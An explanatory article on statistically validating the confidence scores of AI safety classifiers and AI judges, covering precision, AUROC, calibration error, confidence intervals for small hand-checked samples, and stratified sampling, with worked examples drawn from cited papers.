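# Validating the confidence scores of safety classifiers against false detections

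## What a safety classifier's score means and how it can be tested

A safety classifier judges whether a text, image or conversation breaks a content or safety policy. Social platforms run classifiers on users' posts, and AI companies run them on chatbot prompts and answers. Most classifiers return a numerical score along with or instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. A flag may withhold a chatbot's answer, queue a post for human review, or lead to an account ban.

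Some flagged items break the policy (true detections) and some do not (false detections, or false positives). A high score, such as 0.97, is good evidence that a flag is correct for some classifiers but not others. Testers can check this by comparing a classifier's scores with reference labels, which are verdicts from a source they trust more, usually human reviewers.

### Where scores come from

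Many current classifiers are guard models: language models trained to act as safety classifiers for prompts and responses. A guard model writes its verdict as a word, for instance "safe" or "unsafe". Before it writes anything, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every word or word fragment (token) in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to turn these into a probability. Keep only the logits of the label tokens, call them u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", and normalise:

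p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

With u = 3 and s = 1 this gives 0.88. The two probabilities now add up to one, but the formula doesn't ensure that 88% of items with this score are harmful. Some papers report the probability of "unsafe", while others report the model's confidence in whichever label it chose. In the second case, an item with p(unsafe) = 0.05 has a confidence of 0.95 (in "safe"). For items flagged at a threshold of 0.5 or higher, the two numbers are the same.

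An operator can also ask a general language model directly for a confidence score. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had models choose whether to flag an item and state their confidence from 1 to 10, then rescaled that number to run from 0 to 1. A verdict of "flag, 9" becomes a score of about 0.9. Scores stated this way tend to be coarse. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, now an older model, for the probability that an email was phishing. It returned only eleven different values across thousands of emails, while a small classifier they had trained on the task produced 1,176.

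Moderation services return scores without showing how they are calculated. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free service, gives the example of a frame from a war film, which is flagged with scores of 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and close to zero for most of the other eleven categories. The guide describes each score as the model's confidence that the category applies. It also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration over time, because the company keeps upgrading the model. Liu and colleagues excluded such services from their tests, arguing that the scores cannot simply be read as probabilities. Whether the film frame's flag is correct also depends on the policy. OpenAI's category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, so the flag is a true detection under that definition. For a film archive that allows fictional violence,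 the same flag, with the same score of 0.86, would be a false detection.

Image-matching systems score an image by its distance from a known harmful image. The system reduces each image to a short string of bits, called a hash, designed so that similar images get similar hashes, and counts the positions at which the two hashes differ. With PDQ, a 256-bit hash that Facebook released, two unrelated images differ in 128 positions on average, and the designers treat a distance of 30 or less as a confident match. A lower distance means a closer match, but the distance is not a probability. Testers can still check whether true matches have lower distances than false ones.

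### Four outcomes, and what happens when harm is rare

Checking a verdict against a reference label gives one of four outcomes: a true detection or a miss (false negative) if the item is harmful, and a false detection or a correct pass if it is harmless. Hu gives an example of each error from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, flagged someone's harmless account of coming out to their parents. OLMo-2-7B, another open model, passed the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, perhaps because it contains no slur.

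Four rates summarise the counts:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are true detections.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, and it belongs to the traffic, whatever the classifier does.

False-positive rate and precision both concern false detections and are easily confused. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier flags, while precision is the share of flagged items that are actually unsafe. If a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens a million items, of which 0.1% are unsafe, it correctly flags 900 items and wrongly flags 9,990, so its precision is only about 8%.

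| | Harmful items (1,000) | Harmless items (999,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 true detections | 9,990 false detections |
| Not flagged | 100 misses | 989,010 correct passes |

The classifier handles 99% of harmless items correctly, but only 900 of its 10,890 flags are right, a precision of about 8%. Harmless items so outnumber harmful ones that the 1% it wrongly flags far exceed the 90% of harmful items it catches. For half of the flags to be right at this prevalence and recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

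In general, writing π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Bista and colleagues trained a classifier that reached a precision of 0.992 on test data in which about half the emails were phishing or spam. They then removed unwanted emails until these made up 2% of the total, keeping the same classifier and threshold. Precision dropped to 0.707, while recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. A precision figure reported without the prevalence in the test data is therefore of little use for predicting how the classifier would perform elsewhere.

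### Do true detections score higher than false ones?

If the 900 true detections in the table tended to score higher than the 9,990 false ones, the operator could improve on that 8% by raising the threshold or sending reviewers the highest scores first. The usual measure of this tendency is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true detection scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of answers and stated confidences from 33 language models, uses the same definition with correct answers in place of true detections and errors in place of false ones.

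Small cases are easy to work by hand. Suppose a classifier flags five items. Three are true detections, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two are false, with 0.85 and 0.60. That makes six pairs of one true and one false detection. The true detection wins in five of them and loses only where 0.70 meets 0.85, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means that every true detection outscores every false one. At 0.5 the scores carry no information about order, and below 0.5 they point the wrong way. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under that curve equals the pairwise chance.)

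AUROC can be computed only when the sample contains both correct and incorrect results. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), one tested model made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined. The same happens if a reviewer checks twenty flagged items and all are true detections. That result is evidence of high precision, but it doesn't show whether a lower score would indicate a false detection.

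AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on prevalence, as long as the kinds of harmful and harmless items stay the same. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing classifiers across datasets, but it also means that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good precision.

### Does the number match the observed frequency?

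Calibration is agreement between scores and observed frequencies. A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the items it flags with a score of 0.8 are true detections, about 95% of those it flags at 0.95, and so on. In Liu and colleagues' formal definition, the share of correct decisions among all those made with confidence p equals p.

No finite sample has enough items at exactly 0.83 to check this directly, so testers sort items into score bands and compare the mean confidence in each band with the share of correct decisions there. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and bars that fall short of it mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into a single number:

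ECE = sum over bands of (items in band / all items) × |share correct − mean confidence|

Here is a made-up case with 100 flagged items in three bands.

| Score band | Items | Mean score | True detections | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

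The ECE is 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.16, which papers often write as 16%. All three gaps are towards overconfidence, which is visible in the diagram but not in the ECE, because the formula takes absolute values.

An average can also hide the most important errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which evaluates a family of guard models, therefore adds the share of items on which a guard is wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers in the paper's results but had a substantially higher ECE and more of these overconfident errors than the best-calibrated guard, so a real system can rank well and still be badly calibrated.

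Calibration, unlike AUROC, depends heavily on prevalence. Suppose that half the items in a benchmark are harmful, and that 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. At that score, there are four harmful items for every harmless one. If the same classifier is used on traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If nothing else changes, there are now four harmful items for every 999 harmless ones at that score, so the calibrated score would be about 0.004. A calibration result from a balanced benchmark therefore does not apply to live traffic unless it is corrected for the difference in prevalence.

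### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose two classifiers flag the same ten items, and eight of the flags are correct. Classifier P gives all ten a score of 0.80. Since 80% of its flags are correct, it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every true detection has the same score as every false one, so the scores can't be used to find the two mistakes. Classifier Q gives the eight true detections 1.00 and the two false ones 0.99. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is about 0.20 because the two wrong flags also have scores close to 1.

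Both cases are adapted from recent work on whether language models know when they are right. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, compares a model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time, reporting 95% confidence when right and 60% when wrong. The second model has the worse ECE (0.16, calculated from these figures) but is far more useful, since users can tell from its confidence which answers to trust. Classifier Q adapts an example from Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. They regard both properties as vital because users misread a poorly calibrated score and learn nothing from a score that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

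For spotting false detections, P's fault is more serious than Q's. Q is easy to repair. An operator with some labelled items can learn that a score of 0.99 probably marks a false detection, or rescale the scores with a standard method such as temperature scaling, which stretches or squeezes them without changing their order. Rescaling can't help P, because equal scores stay equal. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a score can pick out false detections, and a tester who reports only ECE may not have tested whether it can.

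### Is there a usable threshold?

Operators usually cap the false positive rate, for instance by allowing the classifier to flag at most 1% of harmless items. They need to know the recall at that limit, but AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which they would never use.

Suppose a classifier scores 100 harmful items at 0.90, 950 harmless items at 0.10, and another 50 harmless items at 0.99. A random harmful item outscores a random harmless one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95, which would please many developers. But any threshold low enough to catch the harmful items also flags the 50 high-scoring harmless ones, giving a false positive rate of 5%. Keeping false positives within the 1% budget requires a threshold above 0.99, which reduces recall to zero. Those 50 items cause the whole problem, but they lower the AUROC by only 0.05.

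*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two guards for systems that handle both text and images. One, built by other researchers, writes out a chain of reasoning before its verdict. Its scores were at zero or one 99.8% of the time, which left almost no room to move a threshold, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, produces a probability in a single pass. Its scores were spread over the range, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%.

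An operator with a well-calibrated score still has to choose a good threshold. Na also ran ResponseGuard on answers as they appeared, re-checking after each sentence and stopping the answer once the score reached 0.5. In that mode, it cut off 28.5% of harmless answers, presumably in part because repeated checks give a harmless answer several chances to reach the threshold. Na chose this setting to stop harmful answers early and did not intend it as the strict one, but the result shows that a classifier with a low ECE can still have a high false-positive rate.

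Coarse scores also limit the choice of threshold. GPT-4o, which Bista and colleagues tested alongside Claude, returned only ten different values. One threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught 56% of the unwanted ones, while another flagged 1.5% and caught 89%. With a limit of 1% on legitimate emails flagged, a method had to use the first threshold. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o's single-run scores for setting a threshold under such a limit.

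### All items, or only the flagged ones

Published AUROC figures for safety classifiers usually measure how well the scores separate all harmful items from all harmless ones. This AUROC can be very high even when the scores don't help distinguish mistaken flags from correct ones.

In *Assessing recognition memory using confidence ratings and response times*, Weidemann and Kahana (2016) analysed psychology experiments in which people saw a word, said whether it was old or new to them, and rated how sure they were. They imagine replacing each rating with the roll of a die, so that a six after "old" counts as the strongest evidence for old and a six after "new" as the strongest evidence for new. The AUROC would still be well above 0.5, even though the roll carries no information about the word, because every "old" answer still ranks above every "new" one and most of the answers are right. For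 their 171 participants, it would have been about 0.87.

The same calculation works for the million items above. If the scores are random within the flagged items, and random again within the rest, the area under the curve is

(1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.90 − 0.01) / 2 = 0.945

A classifier can have an overall AUROC of 0.945 even if its scores carry no information beyond whether it flagged an input. In this example, the AUROC among the 10,890 flagged inputs is 0.5, and more than nine in ten of those flags are wrong.

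Weidemann and Kahana avoid this problem by drawing a separate curve within each answer, one for "old" and one for "new". The equivalent for a safety classifier is to measure, among flagged items only, how often a true detection scores higher than a false one. This directly tests whether the score helps against false detections. The result tends to be lower than the AUROC over all items because it excludes the easy comparisons between plainly harmful items and plainly harmless ones far below the threshold. It also applies to only one threshold, since changing the threshold changes which items are flagged and may change the AUROC among them.

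Cacioli and *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* compare the confidence of correct answers with that of incorrect ones, whatever the answer was. In moderation, this comparison can also mislead, because it would pool true detections with correct passes and false detections with misses. In the million-item example, 99.9% of the correct decisions are passes, so the result would mostly reflect whether the classifier assigns higher confidence to its passes than to its false detections. The 900 true detections would barely affect it. Pooling also hides differences between categories. For one model in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, the overall AUROC was 0.712, which combined 0.889 on applied subjects with 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science. Similarly, a classifier's scores could be informative for violent threats but useless for self-harm.

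### How testers get their labels

Reference labels cost money, and they are cheapest to collect for flagged items, which reviewers often look at anyway. Labeling only those items creates what medical researchers call verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result exceeds some level, such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many men below that level have the disease. Likewise, a review of flagged items can measure precision, the AUROC among flagged items and the calibration of scores above the threshold, but it cannot measure recall, because nobody has looked for the misses. It also cannot provide the count of harmless items that passed, which is needed for the false-positive rate, though the total volume of traffic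 gives a fair approximation when harm is rare.

Four test designs are in use. A review of flagged items tests the score directly against false detections, but it often covers only a few dozen items, so chance alone can change the result substantially. A labelled benchmark allows every measure described above, at the prevalence and with the mix of content its makers chose. A sample of only harmless items, such as the 2,000 legitimate emails that Bista and colleagues set aside, gives the false-positive rate and a basis for setting the threshold without collecting harmful material. Measurement on live traffic shows how many flags the classifier raises at the true prevalence, but most items never get a reference label.

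## Hand-checking a few dozen flagged items

A reviewer can check a few dozen flagged items against the policy in an afternoon. Estimating how much chance can distort the result is mostly arithmetic, and a made-up example illustrates the distortion better than a real one.

### Twenty flags, five of them wrong

Suppose a classifier flags every item it scores at 0.5 or above. A reviewer draws twenty flags at random and finds fifteen true detections and five false ones.

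| Verdict | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| True detection (15) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.76, 0.68, 0.61 |
| False detection (5) | 0.97, 0.89, 0.83, 0.64, 0.55 |

Precision in this sample is 15/20, or 75%. The operator wants to know the precision across all the classifier's flags, but another sample of 20 could easily have contained 13 or 17 true detections.

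A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the sample reasonably well. To find the Wilson interval, try out every possible true precision p. If p were correct, the share of true detections in random samples of n flags would vary around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Keep every p for which the observed 75% lies within 1.96 standard deviations. A true precision of 53% just passes, because its standard deviation is 11.2 percentage points and 53 + 1.96 × 11.2 comes to 75. At the other end, 89% just passes too. Writing s for the share in the sample and z for 1.96, the limits are:

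[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If 15 out of 20 checked flags are correct, the interval for the classifier's precision is 53% to 89%.

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, which extends the same distance on either side of the observed share, using the standard deviation calculated at that share. Here it gives 56% to 94%. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that this interval often contains the true value less than 95% of the time, and that this percentage changes erratically with sample size. With a true share of 50%, the interval contains the true value 95.1% of the time for 17 items but only 90.4% for 18. With a true share of 0.5%, which could be the rate of false detections in a very good classifier, the figure is 94.5% for 591 items and 79.2% for 592. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the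 Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a similar Bayesian one.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, is somewhat wider, but it contains the true precision at least 95% of the time, whatever that precision is. Its lower limit is the precision at which 15 or more true detections in 20 would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the precision at which 15 or fewer would. Here it runs from 51% to 91%.

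All three intervals assume that the flags were drawn at random. If the twenty flags come from the top of a queue sorted by score, the results apply only to the highest scores. A sample of twenty from one evening may include six copies of the same viral post, which together provide little more information than one copy.

### Do the scores put the mistakes lower?

These twenty flags make 75 pairs of one true and one false detection. The true detection scores higher in 52 of them and ties in one, so the AUROC is 52.5/75, or 0.70.

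Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula for the uncertainty of such a figure. With A for the AUROC, t for the number of true detections and f for the number of false ones, the standard error is the square root of:

[A(1 − A) + (t − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (f − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (t × f)

Q₁ is the chance that two random true detections both outscore one random false one, and Q₂ is the chance that one random true detection outscores two random false ones. Both depend on the score distribution, but Hanley and McNeil found that its exact shape made little difference and suggested the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

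With A = 0.70, these are 0.538 and 0.576, so the numerator is 0.210 + 0.678 + 0.346 = 1.234. Dividing by 75 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.128. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.70, from about 0.45 to 0.95. It includes 0.5, so chance alone could explain the result. Uninformative scores would produce an AUROC of 0.70 or more in about one check in ten.

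Even this interval is rough. The 75 pairs reuse the same twenty items, and by the formula they are equivalent to only about 13 independent pairs, of which about four are in the wrong order. Hanley and McNeil warn that a symmetric interval becomes unreliable when fewer than five pairs are in the wrong order, and advise using an exact interval instead. For 9 correct pairs out of 13, the exact interval is 0.39 to 0.91.

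More labels help, but slowly. The table keeps the precision at 75% and the AUROC at 0.70 and changes only the number of flags.

| Flags reviewed | True / false | 95% interval for precision | 95% interval for AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 / 5 | 53% to 89% | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| 40 | 30 / 10 | 60% to 86% | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| 200 | 150 / 50 | 69% to 80% | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| 800 | 600 / 200 | 72% to 78% | 0.66 to 0.74 |

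Going from 200 flags to 800 halves the width of the confidence interval, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Comparing two classifiers takes even more labels. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a tester needs 176 items of each class for each classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, assuming the two classifiers are tested on separate samples.

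### Too few mistakes to rank

The number of false detections limits the precision of the AUROC estimate more than the total number of flags does. With only those five false detections, the interval around 0.70 would never become narrower than about 0.51 to 0.89, however many true detections the reviewer added. The scores of a good classifier therefore take a lot of reviewing to test. At 95% precision, a reviewer must read about 1,000 flags to find 50 false ones.

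If only one of the twenty flags is false and it has the lowest score, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but uninformative scores would put that item last 1 time in 20. With two false detections, both would land at the bottom by luck 1 time in 190. With three, it would happen 1 time in 1,140, the number of ways to choose three items from twenty. Three mistakes at the bottom are therefore good evidence that the scores carry some information. But one item can still change the result a lot. If one of the three had the highest score instead, the AUROC would drop to 0.67.

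The Hanley–McNeil formula can't estimate the uncertainty in these perfect results, because it gives a standard error of zero when the AUROC is 1, no matter how few items the reviewer read.

### When the reviewer finds no mistakes

A reviewer may also find that all twenty flags are true detections. If a share q of all flags is false, a random sample of n flags contains no false ones with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A sample of twenty has no false flags 36% of the time if 5% of all flags are false, and 12% of the time if 10% are.

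To get an upper bound on q, find the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20 this gives 13.9%, so the data are still compatible with about one flag in seven being wrong. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. At n = 20 the rule gives 15%, slightly above the exact bound. The upper end of the Wilson interval is 16%, because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at that end rather than 5%.

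The rule also gives the sample size needed to support a target error rate. To show that fewer than 1% of flags are false, a reviewer needs to check about 300 flags and find no false ones. Showing the much lower false-positive rates that operators want on harmless traffic requires checking thousands of harmless items.

### Two published results of zero

Two papers from 2026 report checks that found no false alarms. Neither tests a content-safety classifier, but they show what can explain such a result.

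In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied AI judges that compare answers with source passages. They altered one fact in the passages, for example changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%, and had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answer questions from the altered text. The same three models then checked each answer against the original passages and flagged any factual error. GPT-5.4 also provided the reference label, which recorded whether the answer had adopted the planted falsehood. By that label, 209 of the judges' 1,348 flags (about 16%) were false alarms.

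A human reviewer then read 25 of these apparent false alarms and found none that was clearly false. In two cases the reference label was wrong, one case was unclear, and in the other 22 the judge had caught a different error in the answer. One of those answers avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but linked the agency's recent changes to a lease-accounting rule that the source attributes to another body. The reference label showed only whether the answer repeated one particular falsehood, while the judges had to look for any error.

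Selvam and Ghosh chose the 25 cases to cover different kinds of answer, with a cap on each kind, and state that the check does not estimate how common genuine false alarms are. For a random sample, 0 out of 25 would mean, by the rule of three, that at most about 12% of apparent false alarms are genuine. The exact bound is 11%, or 18% if the one unclear case was a genuine false alarm. One person made all the judgements. The diagnosis of the problem with the label is better supported, since 22 of the 25 cases had the same cause. A moderation team could have the same problem if its reviewers record only whether a post is hate speech while the classifier also flags threats.

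The other result comes from *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which describes SkillFortify, a scanner for "skills", the add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. The scanner flagged none of 270 harmless skills, and the Wilson interval for its false-positive rate is 0 to 1.4%. But a program had generated those skills to contain nothing malicious. Legitimate skills in real use often run other programs and connect to the network, as malicious ones do, and Bhardwaj calls a sample of such real skills "the sterner test". The 1.4% upper limit applies only to skills like the generated ones. Testing thousands more of them would narrow the interval but wouldn't make it apply to real skills.

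Even if the false-positive rate really is 1.4%, the scanner could give users far more false alarms than real detections. Bhardwaj cites a scan of 98,380 published skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, a prevalence of 0.16%. At that prevalence, and with the 93% recall that SkillFortify had on the benchmark, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

The benchmark also included 270 malicious skills. The scanner missed 20 of them, including all eight that relied on dependency confusion, in which a harmful package takes the name of a trusted internal one. All 250 of the scanner's flags were correct, but a reviewer who read only those flags would not have learned about the misses.

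### What twenty flags can settle

One counterexample refutes a universal claim. If a developer says that scores above 0.95 are never wrong, the false detection at 0.97 in the made-up check disproves it, provided the reviewer judged the item correctly.

A small check will also catch a classifier whose flags are mostly wrong. The classifier in the earlier million-item example had a precision of about 8%. If a reviewer checked twenty of its flags at random, the chance of finding ten or more true detections would be about one in a million, so the reviewer would almost certainly notice the problem.

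The most useful finding is often a cause shared by several false detections. If four of the five false detections are news reports that quote a threat, a developer can start looking at how the classifier handles quotations, even though the share of all false detections with this cause could be anywhere from 38% to 96%.

Claims about particular score bands need many more labels. In the made-up check, the ten flags scored at 0.90 or above have a mean score of 0.96, and nine are true detections. The other ten have a mean score of 0.75, and six are true. These counts are too small to show that the classifier is well calibrated at the top and overconfident lower down. The Wilson intervals are 60% to 98% for the upper band and 31% to 83% for the lower, so each includes its band's mean score. The sample fits a perfectly calibrated classifier and a badly calibrated one about equally well. It also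 doesn't establish that the upper band is more reliable, since a split at least this favourable to it would arise by chance 15% of the time if the two bands were equally reliable.

Error rates for subgroups are even harder to estimate. If four of the twenty flags are in Spanish and all four are correct, up to 53% of the classifier's Spanish flags could still be wrong.

### A better use of the same labels

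A team that can label a few dozen items will usually learn more by spreading them across the range of scores, including scores below the threshold. Suppose, in another made-up example, that a classifier with the same threshold of 0.5 has scored 100,000 items and flagged 1,000. The reviewer draws 12 random items from each of five score bands instead of reading 60 flagged items.

| Score band | Items | Harmful, of 12 labelled | 95% interval for harmful share | Estimated harmful items |
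|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 200 | 11 | 65% to 99% | 183 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 8 | 39% to 86% | 200 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 500 | 4 | 14% to 61% | 167 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 (not flagged) | 4,000 | 1 | 1% to 35% | 333 |
| Below 0.1 (not flagged) | 95,000 | 0 | 0% to 24% | 0 |

In the three flagged bands, 23 of the 36 labelled items (64%) are harmful. That figure overstates precision, because the reviewer took as many items from the small top band as from the large lower ones. Weighting each band by its size gives an estimated 183 + 200 + 167 = 550 true detections among the classifier's flags, a precision of 55%.

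This method doesn't require good scores. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends it for platforms that must report their error rates, and notes that the estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is inaccurate, because a human makes the final decision on each sampled item. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise. Pinterest applies the same principle without bands in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). Each item's chance of selection can rise with its risk score, and the estimate weights each sampled item by one over that chance. If selection depends too heavily on the risk scores, a few items with large weights may dominate the estimate.

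How to divide the labels depends on the question. According to *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016), the variance of a weighted estimate like this one is the sum of the bands' variances, each multiplied by the square of the band's share of all items. In the example, 12 labels per flagged band give a standard error of 8.1 percentage points for precision, hardly better than the 8.3 from 36 flags drawn at random. Large bands with mixed results add the most uncertainty, so moving labels to them reduces the standard error. With 5 labels in the top band, 12 in the middle and 19 in the lowest flagged band, it falls to 7.2 points, about what 48 random flags would give. A team doesn't know in advance which bands are mixed, but an earlier check of twenty flags gives a rough idea.

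Checking equal numbers of flags from each score band is better for testing the score itself. In the example, 11 of 12 flags in the top band are correct, compared with 4 of 12 in the lowest flagged band. If the two bands were equally reliable, a gap at least this large in the top band's favour would occur only about 1 time in 200. A random draw of 36 flags would have included only about seven from the top band.

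The gains can be larger for recall. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested the method in a simulation of a language model that picks out rare paragraphs about wages from notes of meetings with businesses. Compared with random sampling, taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, but cut the spread of the precision estimate only from 0.045 to 0.036.

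That simulation used 600 labels, while the made-up example has only 24 for everything below the threshold. Those 24 still give some warning that the threshold may miss harmful items. One of the twelve items checked between 0.1 and 0.5 was harmful, which suggests about 330 misses in that band, though the interval runs from about 60 to 1,400. Mixing in unflagged items also lets the reviewers work without knowing which items the classifier flagged.

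The lowest band is the main obstacle to measuring recall. The reviewer found no harmful items among the 12 checked there, but that result is compatible with up to 24% of the band being harmful, or about 23,000 missed items. A single harmful item among the 12 would have counted as about 7,900. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a way for people to build their own image classifiers quickly, rejected weighted sampling partly because the lowest band can receive such an extreme weight, and used the labels unweighted instead. Unweighted labels are reasonable for comparing models on the same images, but they cannot give precision or recall on real traffic.

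*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2019) reports that uniform samples of YouTube videos usually contain too few violations for an accurate estimate, so YouTube's analysts also sample unevenly and weight the results to correct for it. Meta samples more heavily where people see more violations, but it still needs very large samples for the rarest types. A team with 60 labels should report its precision with an interval and treat its recall as unknown.

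## Checking AI judges against a few hundred human labels

Researchers who test whether a model gives harmful answers often have thousands of answers to grade, so they use an AI judge, a language model that labels each answer safe or unsafe. People then label a sample of the same answers to check the judge. If the sample includes both answers the judge labeled safe and answers it labeled unsafe, a few hundred human labels can give rough estimates of precision, recall and the false-positive rate.

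### Rebuilding the table for 500 responses

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that makes speech-understanding models refuse harmful spoken requests. The paper's judge was Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Annotators checked the judge on 500 responses from five models, some with the defence and some without. They did not know which model had answered, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided.

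| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: unsafe | 183 true detections | 3 misses | 186 |
| Human: safe | 43 false detections | 271 correct passes | 314 |
| Total | 226 | 274 | 500 |

If the human labels are right, the judge's precision is 183/226, or 81% (Wilson interval 75% to 86%). Its false-positive rate is 43/314, or 13.7% (10% to 18%), and its recall is 183/186, or 98.4% (95% to 99%). Its false-negative rate is 3/186, or 1.6%. Lin and colleagues report this rate as 3/500, but that denominator includes the safe responses, which can't be false negatives.

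In this sample, 37% of responses are unsafe. If 1% of 10,000 responses were unsafe, a judge with the same recall and false-positive rate would correctly flag about 98 and wrongly flag about 1,356, so its precision would be about 7%.

### One cause behind all 43 false detections

Lin and colleagues read the 43 false detections. In each, the model clearly refused, then added harmless material on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous or what the user could legitimately do instead. They conclude that the judge was reacting to the topic.

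Some false detections may have high scores. False detections of borderline items tend to score near the threshold, so raising it slightly would remove them. But suppose a judge treats discussion of forged bank statements as evidence of harm. A refusal that explains why forgery is a crime contains much of that evidence, perhaps as much as an answer that helps the forger. Both could score 0.95, and no threshold would separate them.

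We can't tell from the published labels whether this happened, because they are only "safe" or "unsafe". To test it, one would compute the judge's probability of "unsafe" for all 226 flagged responses and compare the 183 true detections with the 43 false ones. With a sample this size, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, which is precise enough to be useful.

### A false-positive rate with the wrong denominator

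In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) put harmful requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus in English and in Hausa, a West African language. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the 1,440 responses and labelled 933 of them (64.8%) unsafe. Two experts annotated 270 of the responses. The paper reports that the judge matched their labels on 234, with a precision of 94.4%, a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%.

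The paper also reports 26 misses, which is 9.6% of all 270 responses. So the false-negative rate is a share of all the responses, when it should be a share of the unsafe ones. If the false-positive rate is also a share of all 270, 3.7% means 10 false detections. The two kinds of error then add up to 36, which matches the number of disagreements. With 10 false detections, a precision of 94.4% requires 167 to 170 true detections, which leaves 64 to 67 harmless responses that the judge correctly passed. The judge therefore wrongly flagged 10 of 74 to 77 harmless responses, or about 13%.

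The table uses 167 true detections, the count that best fits the paper's other figures.

| | As published | Over the right group |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 10/270 = 3.7% | 10/77 = 13.0% |
| Miss rate | 26/270 = 9.6% | 26/193 = 13.5% |

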